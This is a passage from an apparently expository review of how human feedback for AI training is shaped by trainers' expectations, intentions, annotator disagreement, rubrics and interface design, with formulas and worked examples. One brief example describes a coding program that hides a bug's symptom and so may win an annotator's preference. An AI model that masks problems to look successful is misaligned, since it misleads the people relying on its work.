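$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

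Suppose that crossing the green is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green, but −4 for one that always takes the shortest route. Once a dog always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, because it is no better than what the dog already does.

This would explain why trainers praise less as a learner improves. Fatigue could have the same effect, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for a change from praise to punishment rather than just less praise. Ho and colleagues also saw rewards for correct steps shrink as a dog improved, but the rewards stayed positive even after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days.

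MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around the advantage. Many reinforcement-learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. The critic's estimate is, on average, equal to the advantage. If people already give feedback of this kind, they can take the critic's place:

1. The learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$.
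2. The trainer gives feedback $f$, which is positive if the action was better than the learner's usual behaviour and negative if it was worse.
3. COACH changes the learner's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$, the action's current probability, compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. Without feedback, nothing changes, so the learner keeps a good habit when the praise stops. An algorithm that treats feedback as the fixed value of an action can unlearn the habit as praise declines.

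The researchers used a version of COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. This version allowed for people's reaction times by applying feedback to what the robot had done a fraction of a second earlier.

MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH settles on a policy it can't improve with small changes if the feedback equals the advantage. But the feedback in their experiment didn't quite meet this condition. When an "alright" dog took the detour for the third time, its behaviour was no better or worse than usual, so the advantage was zero, but people gave it the harshest average feedback of the three groups. They may have been annoyed that the dog hadn't responded to their earlier corrections. If so, people compare a learner with the progress they expected as well as with its past behaviour.

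### When to take people literally

An algorithm that tries to account for people's intentions can also get them wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether the grass is off limits. The person may just be walking, or choosing a route to show the robot the rule.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed or forbidden. If it is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement. If it is allowed, a person who is just walking uses the grass half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses it. The robot then sees a person on the pavement. It calculates a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is just walking, and a 100% chance if it assumes the person is teaching.

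A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker therefore still guesses correctly, but with less confidence than it could have. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will be certain and wrong a third of the time.

Milli and Dragan proved that a version of this holds for any task in which the person and the robot want the same result. Let $H_0$ be a person who simply acts, and $R_0$ a robot that responds in the best way to such a person. Let $H_1$ be a person who adapts to $R_0$ in order to teach it, and $R_1$ a robot that responds in the best way to $H_1$. If $U$ measures how well a pair does, then

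$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

Each step of the proof follows from a definition: no robot does better than $R_0$ with a person who isn't teaching ($H_0$), teaching $R_0$ is at least as good as not teaching it, and no robot does better than $R_1$ with a person who is teaching ($H_1$). So if the robot has to be wrong about the person, it is safer to take a teacher literally than to read lessons into ordinary behaviour. The proof doesn't require people to teach perfectly, only that their attempts to teach don't make things worse.

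Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people were only trying to score, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The literal algorithm did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, even with the people who were teaching, although the difference wasn't significant. In theory, the algorithm that expected teaching should have done best with them. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation does more harm to an algorithm that relies on teaching. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still be worse at inferring their goals.

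In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about language. In their example, an expert can tell a mushroom picker to take the spotted red one, which helps now, or explain which colours are good to eat, which also helps later. The expert's choice depends on how long the picker will work alone. An algorithm that assumes the wrong length of time can misread the advice, but Sumers and colleagues show that it can reduce this risk by estimating the length of time and the expert's preferences together. Accounting for a speaker's intentions seems to work best when the algorithm remains uncertain about them.

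In preference training, developers take annotators' choices literally, assuming they picked the response they thought was better. Milli and Dragan's results give some reason to keep doing this unless a developer knows what else the annotators had in mind. The results don't justify treating praise as points for a learner to collect, and most of the dog trainers didn't mean it that way.

### Good results or good decisions

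Even people who sincerely choose the better option can mean different things by "better". In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips from a delivery game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People could prefer the clip in which the vehicle scores more or the one in which it makes better decisions.

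The most common formula in preference training assumes that they look at the score. If $R_A$ is the number of points the vehicle collects in clip A, called its partial return, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The alternative uses regret, which measures how much a clip has reduced the best total that was possible at the start:

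$$\text{regret}_A = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(R_A + V^*(\text{end}_A)\big), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$$

Here $V^*$ is the best total still available from a given position. (This version applies to games without chance.)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, and the best possible total is 45. In clip A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up three coins. Its partial return is 0, but it is now eight moves away, so the best possible total has fallen to 42. In clip B, it drives three moves toward its destination. Its partial return is −3, but a total of 45 is still possible. The partial-return formula predicts that people will choose A 95% of the time, while the regret formula predicts they will choose B 95% of the time. If people choose B and the developer uses the partial-return formula, the reward model may learn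 that people dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the existing formula without changing what they valued, whereas most researchers look for a formula that fits people better. They tried three interventions and tested one of them, training, in a second game as well.

| Intervention | Aimed at partial return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | Worked | Worked |
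| Teach people to calculate it | Worked | Worked |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | Worked | No clear effect |
| Change only the question | Small effect | No significant effect |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical in real training, because a developer who could calculate them would already know what people value. Training people is practical, but the groups had only ten people each, and those who learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused in the second game. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already matched the regret formula quite well, and better than people trained in partial return matched the partial return formula.

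To encourage people to use partial return, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third standard instead made people's choices fit the regret formula significantly better, so developers should test a new question before relying on it.

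A closer fit usually led to a better reward model, but not always. People who learned to calculate partial return followed the formula closely, yet the algorithm inferred comparatively poor rewards from their choices in the same game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction between judging results and judging decisions largely disappears when annotators compare single chatbot responses. It could matter when they compare parts of a longer task. Suppose that after an hour, one coding program has found the cause of a bug but hasn't changed anything, while another has hidden the symptom. An annotator who judges results so far might prefer the second program, and one who judges decisions would prefer the first. Developers can at least tell annotators which to judge.

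### People who know they are training an AI

People may also answer differently because they want to influence what an AI learns. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Each of 213 participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half apparently from people and half from an AI. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

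People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than those who didn't, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. People behaved the same way in a second experiment when only others would face the AI, which suggests they weren't just trying to get better offers for themselves later. They gave up only a little money, though. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, because the researchers paid a bonus of 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round.

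The effect has held up in further experiments. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study involved roughly 200 to 300 people, and the change persisted after participants learned that their answers were no longer training anything. In three more experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), accepting unfair offers in the game would have earned people the most both immediately and later. People still rejected them, which the researchers take as a sign that participants were acting on intuition rather than a calculated plan.

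The same could happen with chatbots. Someone might enjoy a crude joke but mark it down because they don't think an AI should tell such jokes to everyone. That rating may be more useful to a developer who wants to know how a chatbot should behave, but it is misleading for predicting what the person will enjoy. A dataset that combines annotators' labels with the choices of users who don't know they are training a model could mix views about how a chatbot should behave with personal preferences. For feedback on language models, the evidence is "shown only in similar tasks", because the participants were making decisions about money rather than judging responses.

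### When expectations rise with the model

Policy-dependent feedback becomes a problem for language models if a developer pools ratings of different versions of a model. Suppose annotators score responses out of ten relative to what they have come to expect. They give 5 to a response of average quality for the current version, and add or subtract a point for each point of quality above or below that average.

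| Version | Average quality | Average score | Score for a response of quality 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The model has improved greatly, but its average score hasn't changed. Pooling scores from different versions makes the problem worse, because a response of quality 5 from version 1 gets a 6, while a response of quality 7 from version 3 gets only a 4. A reward model trained on both would learn to score the worse response higher. This is a systematic error, so collecting more scores in the same way wouldn't correct it. Even if expectations rose only half as fast as quality, both responses would get a 6, and the reward model would learn to score them equally.

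Comparing two responses from the same version avoids the problem, just as it does when an annotator becomes stricter about everything. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are their qualities and $b$ is what the annotator has come to expect, the difference between their scores is

$$(q_A - b) - (q_B - b) = q_A - q_B$$

The expectation cancels out when a person compares two responses. With version 3, responses of quality 9 and 7 would get scores of 6 and 4. With version 1, they would get 10 and 8. The gap is two points both times, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer still depends on the user's expectation, so approval rates from different years may not be comparable.

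An annotator's expectations cancel out only if they apply equally to both responses. After weeks of long-winded answers, an annotator might choose a short one even though it leaves out something important, just as the dog trainers praised a detour because it was better than crossing the green. Once the model has learned to be brief, those labels still favour brevity, and a reward model trained on them could make its answers too short. Developers could limit this by recording which version of the model produced each pair and giving less weight to old comparisons.

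The evidence that expectations change feedback in this way comes from people training virtual dogs, so for language models the prediction is graded "shown only in similar tasks". Researchers could test it by having one group of annotators read 50 responses from a weak model and another group read 50 from a strong one. Both groups would then score and compare the same new responses. If expectations only shift the baseline, the group that saw the weak model should give higher scores, but both groups should make the same choices between pairs. If their choices also differ, switching from scores to comparisons won't fully remove the effect of expectations.

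## How one person's criteria reach another person

A teacher who trains a model for their own use doesn't have to put their criteria into words. A musician who wants a gentle sound, for example, can reject the harsh ones. A developer who hires annotators has to write the criteria down, and the annotators apply them to responses the developer has never seen. Annotators fill gaps in the instructions by guessing what the developer wants or by using their own preferences.

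### What a label leaves out

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues asked people to apply someone else's criteria when giving feedback to a program. They took 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders, such as "Personal" and "Resume", and used two simple learning algorithms to predict each email's folder. Thirteen students studied 40 of the sorted emails to learn how the owner used the folders. The students then went through other emails on paper, each with a predicted folder and an explanation, such as a rule or a list of keywords. They could correct the folder and make any suggestions they liked for improving the program.

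The students made about 500 remarks, in which the researchers counted 331 criticisms and suggested changes. Of these, 53% concerned which words or other features the program should consider, and another 12% concerned how much weight it should give them. One student wanted it to treat punctuation mistakes as a sign of a personal email. Another said an email belonged in "Enron News" because the company's chairman had sent it. A corrected label would have recorded the right folder but not these reasons. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use about half of the suggestions without major changes.

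Forty examples were not enough to teach the students the owner's criteria. After the students corrected the program's predictions, only 71% to 72% of the emails were in the folder the owner had chosen. In 6% of cases the students wrongly rejected the prediction, and in 22% both they and the program disagreed with the owner. The owner may have misfiled some emails, and the predictions may have swayed the students, but some of the owner's choices probably depended on things nobody else knew.

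Richer feedback can also be harder to use. When Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) let people suggest keywords early in a program's training, the program became more accurate, but its behaviour often fluctuated widely at first.

Teachers can make a concept easier to pass on by breaking it into parts, which Ng, Suh and Ramos call knowledge decomposition in *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues watched 20 people do this while teaching an imaginary learner, played by researchers, to label documents as "business", "food" or both. When the learner didn't understand a term, people broke it down further. To explain a "header", for example, they referred to font size and the order of the content. They also gave rules, such as labelling a document "food" if certain words appeared more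 than five times, and some drew stars to show how much a clue should count.

The learner's questions encouraged teachers to explain terms they had taken for granted, whereas an annotator who is puzzled by a written guideline may have nobody to ask. Some teachers also made assumptions that didn't fit the task. A document could be about both business and food, but many teachers looked only for clues that pointed to just one of the two, and some dismissed "money" as too general.

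Even long explanations rely on the reader's common sense. In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, Newman, Wang and colleagues asked 75 people to each label 20 photographs and spend at least a minute explaining each label to a computer. Of the 1,500 explanations, 26% mentioned things that weren't in the photograph, and only about 15% made the logic explicit with connections such as "and" or "or". One person described a nightstand as a small table beside a bed for people to put things on. A reader can't tell from this description whether the bed is essential, or whether a small table in a hallway would also count as a nightstand.

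### Labelling before writing the rules

It is hard to write a rule for a case that nobody has thought of. In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), crowdworkers therefore look for the difficult cases before anyone writes detailed guidelines. Suppose a requester, the person who needs the labels, wants to know which web pages are about cats:

1. Several workers label each page. If they agree, the label stands.
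2. If they disagree, they explain their labels. One might write that a page about lions counts because lions are cats, and another that it doesn't because the requester probably means pets.
3. The workers read one another's explanations and sort the disputed pages into categories, such as "big cats" and "cat toys".
4. The requester decides which categories count as "cats", and each decision applies to all the pages in that category.

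This resembles structured labelling, except that disagreements between workers show which pages are difficult. A requester who later changes their mind about lions can reverse one decision without paying for new labels.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary crowdsourced labelling. The requester can recover some of the extra cost by reusing the categories for other definitions of the concept. Workers who collaborated produced more accurate labels, for less money, than workers using a version without collaboration. Revolt can't catch a misunderstanding that all the workers share, because they would agree in the first step and never explain their labels.

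The researchers also criticise the common practice of screening out workers who give unexpected labels. If the guidelines are incomplete, a careful worker may have interpreted them differently, and rejecting the work discards information about what the guidelines left out.

### Two readings of "helpful"

Preference labels usually come without explanations, and developers often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose a developer asks five annotators to choose the more helpful response in 100 pairs, each written for a user who has had a setback. For a user who has failed a driving test for the third time, for example, one response explains how to book another test and lists common mistakes. The other acknowledges the disappointment, says that many people fail more than once and mentions that the user can book again. Three annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and always choose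 the first kind of response, while two take it to mean supportive and always choose the second.

The majority chooses the informative response all 100 times, so the dataset looks the same as if the instruction had been clear and everyone had agreed. If one of the two people in that majority is replaced by someone who takes "helpful" to mean supportive, the majority then chooses the supportive response all 100 times, even though the instruction is the same.

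Keeping all 500 labels would show how they split but not why. With 300 labels for the informative response and 200 against it, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of about 0.41 points, the same as if everyone slightly preferred that response.

Statistical corrections for unreliable annotators could make matters worse. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and infers one true label for each pair. This makes sense if people disagree because some are careless, but it would probably treat the two supportive annotators in the example as unreliable, since the others always outvote them.

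Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, show that real reward models also hide disagreement. They studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After excluding pairs on which people expressed only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then trained a reward model on the second dataset's combined scores, which ran from 1 to 5. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, but 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other. Training on each person's judgement separately did not solve the problem.

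A different kind of reward model, which predicted a range of scores for each response to reflect how much people might differ, was better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. It scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to find the driving-test pairs but would still have to learn why people disagreed about them.

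The evidence that reward models hide disagreement is therefore graded "shown in language-model feedback". The evidence that vague instructions cause the disagreement is weaker because it comes mainly from ordinary labelling, as in Revolt, so that part of the prediction is graded "shown only in similar tasks".

### How much annotators decide for themselves

Some developers deliberately leave the criteria open. For an early dataset, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, according to a passage quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, by contrast, chose annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers.

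Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who have discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. To measure annotators' discretion, they took pairs of responses from two safety datasets, one of them from Anthropic, and asked GPT-4o which response each of 21 principles favoured. The principles included "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs, so the annotator had to decide which mattered more. In the other pairs, the principles agreed on a response or favoured neither.

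When the principles favoured one response, annotators chose the other in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the second dataset. These disagreements don't show that the labels were arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues call them. The researchers chose the 21 principles themselves, so the annotators weren't trying to apply them, and GPT-4o may have misjudged which response some principles favoured. Ordinary inconsistency, which was considerable even among people judging answers to their own questions, could also explain much of the 28.9%.

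The researchers also tested whether models learned the annotators' priorities. They ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict, then counted how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order. In Anthropic's dataset, two reward models trained on the human labels reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs. Two language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44%.

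The last step of training barely changed this result, since the same language models had reversed 69% and 39% before it. The result therefore doesn't show that the annotators' priorities got lost in that step. The researchers also asked the models to choose between responses, whereas training had rewarded them for writing good ones. A model could learn to write in line with the annotators' priorities without becoming better at judging other responses, so the test doesn't show how much of those priorities reached the models' own writing.

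### Rubrics and written principles

A developer can leave less to annotators' discretion by writing down what matters for each prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used a language model to write a rubric for every prompt before any responses existed, which prevents the rubric from copying features of the responses. A judging model then decides whether a response meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. If $v_i$ is the resulting mark (1, ½ or 0) and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, the rubric score is

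$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for the driving-test prompt might produce these marks:

| Criterion | Informative response | Supportive response |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to book another test | 1 | ½ |
| Lists common mistakes | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the disappointment | 0 | 1 |

If the weights are 2, 2 and 1, the informative response scores higher, 0.8 to 0.4. If they are 1, 1 and 3, the supportive response scores higher, 0.7 to 0.4. The developer can now see the priorities behind the score and change them, though the rubric doesn't determine what "helpful" should mean.

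Weng and colleagues combined the rubric score with an overall rating and computer-program checks for exact requirements such as a word limit. On a benchmark that tests whether a judge can identify the better response, the combination raised one model's score from 66.3 to 78.1 and a stronger model's from 80.0 to 85.1. The researchers also used it to train four language models, whose average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains were measured against the same models before training, so they don't show that rubrics work better than human preference labels. Further tests suggest that each part contributed.

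This method needs no human labels, and a developer can reuse each rubric for every response to the same prompt. But the judging model has to assess every criterion separately, which takes more computation than producing a single score. Benchmark results don't show whether the rubrics match what the developer or users wanted. A language model wrote the rubrics from the prompt alone, so it had to guess what a good answer would be, much as an annotator does with vague instructions.

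Principles that apply to every prompt, such as those in the constitution Anthropic published for Claude, leave more room for interpretation. Buyl and colleagues report that Claude critiqued and revised its own responses during training using one principle at a time. This doesn't settle which principle should prevail when two conflict. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A chatbot that puts accuracy first might mention possible serious illnesses, while one that puts reducing anxiety first might tell the user to relax and get more sleep. The published principles show outsiders what the developer values, but not how it would resolve this case.

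### Unclear instructions or different values

Clearer instructions are the wrong remedy for disagreement among annotators who understand the question but want different things. How a developer should treat that disagreement depends on why it consulted the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

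If annotators stand in for the developer, a label the developer would reject is a mistake. If they represent the public, the developer has no reason to expect agreement, and instructions that force them to agree would hide what the public wants. Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each aspect of a response. A developer might set its own policy on length, ask doctors whether medical advice is accurate, and ask a representative group which jokes are too offensive. The wording of the question should fit the role. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are being asked for the developer's view, while those asked whether a system should be able to produce a response are being invited to decide for themselves.

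Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement in preference data reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes. They read samples of disputed pairs and identified possible causes, often more than one per pair. They cited differences over length in 38% to 44% of the pairs, unclear requests from users in 20% to 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% to 24%.

But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts, which is not enough to establish why people chose as they did. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who chooses the shorter response may prefer brevity or may think the developer prefers it. Some of the disagreement may also come from people who would answer differently on another day, as the crowdworkers who labelled texts twice often did.

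In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to choosing a single best response, because several may be valid from different points of view. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In their study, 20 Malaysians judged whether responses were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

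This figure is less informative than it looks because participants accepted 65% of the responses overall. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had about a 72% chance of winning at least two of the three votes, and more than one response would have done so for about 80% of the prompts. The written reasons are better evidence of real differences, because some participants gave coherent cultural or practical grounds for accepting responses that a single-winner vote would have discarded.

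In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to separate unclear items from disagreements between people. Participants rated how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was, using a tool that measured how unsure each person felt and how much people disagreed. The researchers added context to items that left individuals unsure. When people disagreed, a group discussed the item and wrote new guidelines.

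Context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments among the 10% of items where uncertainty was highest. The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs but only 11% for comments among the 10% of items with the most disagreement. This may be because judgements of toxicity depend more on values, which guidelines can't reconcile, although better guidelines might have reduced disagreement further. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, perhaps because people who understood a comment better were more certain of their different views.

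In the driving-test example, a developer could try to find out why the five annotators disagree by asking them three questions about each pair: which response is more informative, which is more supportive, and which the chatbot should give this user. If they agree on all three, they probably disagreed before only about what "helpful" means. If they agree on the first two but not the third, they have different priorities, and defining "helpful" more precisely won't change that.

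The developer should ask these questions before explaining what it meant by "helpful". Once annotators know the developer wants informative answers, all five may choose them, even those who still think the user needed support. Their agreement would show that they can follow the instruction, but not that they share the values behind it.

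## How the question and the screen shape the label

Annotators who agree on what "helpful" means may still give different labels on different screens, because the design of a screen, like the wording of a survey question, can change people's answers. The designer decides whether people score responses or choose between them, whether they can declare a tie, which response comes first and how much they see at once.

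These decisions can affect accuracy, agreement and speed in different ways. Accuracy is how often labels match a correct answer that researchers have established in some other way. Many studies measure only agreement between annotators, because nobody knows the correct answer.

### Five versions of one task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people in the United States to label tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, all with the same definitions, examples and 3,000 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

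| Version | Tweets labelled offensive | Tweets labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

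People applied each label least often when the two questions shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use this layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two versions, people found less of whichever problem they looked for second, perhaps because they were tired by then.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) calculated that the standard deviation of these percentages across the five versions is 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The gap between the highest and lowest version is about seven points for each label. Some of this variation probably comes from the people, since five groups of about 180 would differ a little even if they all used the same screen. The percentages also don't show which version is most accurate, because there is no agreed list of which tweets are hateful.

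The differences carried over into trained models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each version and tested them on labels from all five. For offensive language, the classifiers trained on the one-screen labels did worst, with an average accuracy of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the others. But classifiers predicted labels from their own version no better than labels from other versions. This suggests that the screens changed how readily or carefully people said yes, more than what they understood by "offensive".

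Effects of this kind have been shown only in tasks similar to preference labeling, because the participants were judging tweets. Researchers have tested some other parts of the screen using responses from language models.

### Scores or choices

A developer can ask people to score each response separately or to choose between two. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Each expert judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, choosing one painting or a tie each time.

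The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and compared it with the ranking of the five experts who had judged the same paintings. Experts' correlations with the group, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for choices and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. Agreement was lower for scores partly because experts used the scale differently. The most severe gave an average score of 2.30 and the most generous 3.65, and the share of an expert's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Choosing between two paintings avoids this problem, and it also helps when one annotator becomes stricter over time.

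The comparison also favours choices in other ways. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one score per quality, so a careless choice mattered less than a careless score. Scoring fifty paintings on a five-point scale must also produce many ties. To allow for the first problem, Zhao and colleagues worked out which painting in each pair each expert had scored higher. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly and on 28.7% when the researchers inferred their choices from scores. The experts had also seen all the paintings before they began to compare them, which may have made their choices more consistent.

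Comparing produced more agreement than scoring but took much longer. The 15 experts spent about seven hours in total on scoring and 108 on comparing. One expert's choices took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. Three experts' scores took less than an hour and a half in total and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. These correlations are only roughly comparable because they use different group rankings, but they suggest that a developer with a fixed budget might do better to hire more people to give scores. This applies mainly to ranking a whole collection, because a single pair took about as long to judge as a single painting, and preference training doesn't require comparing every response with dozens of others.

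Format can also affect which language model appears better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5 score responses and choose between them, then trained one reward model on the scores and another on the choices. Each reward model picked the best of several responses written by the same small language model. People then judged the picks against a reference model's responses, again using both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small model's win rate.

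| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on choices | Reward model trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing between responses | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| By scoring each response from 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 |

Each reward model did better when people judged in the format it was trained on. However, a one-point lead is too small to show that the order reversed, so it is safer to say that the clear advantage of training on choices disappeared when people gave scores.

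Bansal and colleagues also found that people's scores and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs. This figure overstates the effect of format, partly because it includes cases where someone gave two responses the same score but preferred one in a direct comparison, and partly because people also disagree when the format stays the same. A fourth person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. Still, the researchers noticed that people gave higher scores to responses packed with information but put more weight on accuracy when comparing responses directly. The effect of format is therefore "shown in language-model feedback".

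Scores and choices matched much better in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators first scored two responses from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the scores correlated with the stated preference at 0.90. But someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to choose the lower-scored one, so collecting both judgements together probably makes them more consistent.

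With these data, the feedback format made little difference to the reward model. On a benchmark of response pairs, a model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. A model trained on choices reached 91.5%, or 92.7% when strong preferences counted for more. Training on scores and then choices gave 93.7%. A developer with the budget for both can use scores to judge how good a response is and choices to separate responses with equal scores.

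### Ties and forced choices

People vary widely in how often they use a tie button to say that they see no difference. Among the painting experts, one never declared a tie and another did so for 25.7% of pairs. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ties hid real differences in quality, though some experts may instead have been more candid about close pairs.

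Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or say that neither was valid. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that choices can capture differences that scores do not.

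However, random answers could produce some of these preferences. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers. Suppose the annotators see no difference and each tosses a coin to decide which response is "slightly better". The pair appears to have a clear winner if at least three coins match, which happens 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four, and always with five. Many of the 45.5% may be real preferences, but readers can't tell how many from that figure alone.

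Forced choice also left ties in the data. When annotators disagreed about a pair, their answers often averaged to about zero, and the researchers discarded these pairs, which made up 22% of the total. A tie button would have distinguished close calls from pairs on which annotators held opposite views.

Developers who do collect ties can use them in training. Zhao and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes them. If $d$ is the difference between the scores of A and B, then

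$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ reflects how readily people declare ties. If $\nu$ is 1 and the responses are equally good, each of the three answers has a probability of one third. If A is two points better, people choose A 67% of the time, declare a tie 24% of the time and choose B 9% of the time. Leaving out the ties, A wins 88% of the time, just as in the ordinary formula. For someone who never declares a tie, $\nu$ is zero and the two formulas are the same. Since people differ so much, a developer would do well to estimate $\nu$ separately for each annotator.

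Two responses can also be equally bad. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges in several languages, people sometimes marked both responses in a pair as containing made-up information. They still picked a winner in 53% of these pairs, and the AI judge did so in 87%. A separate "both unacceptable" button would let developers leave such pairs out.

### Which response comes first

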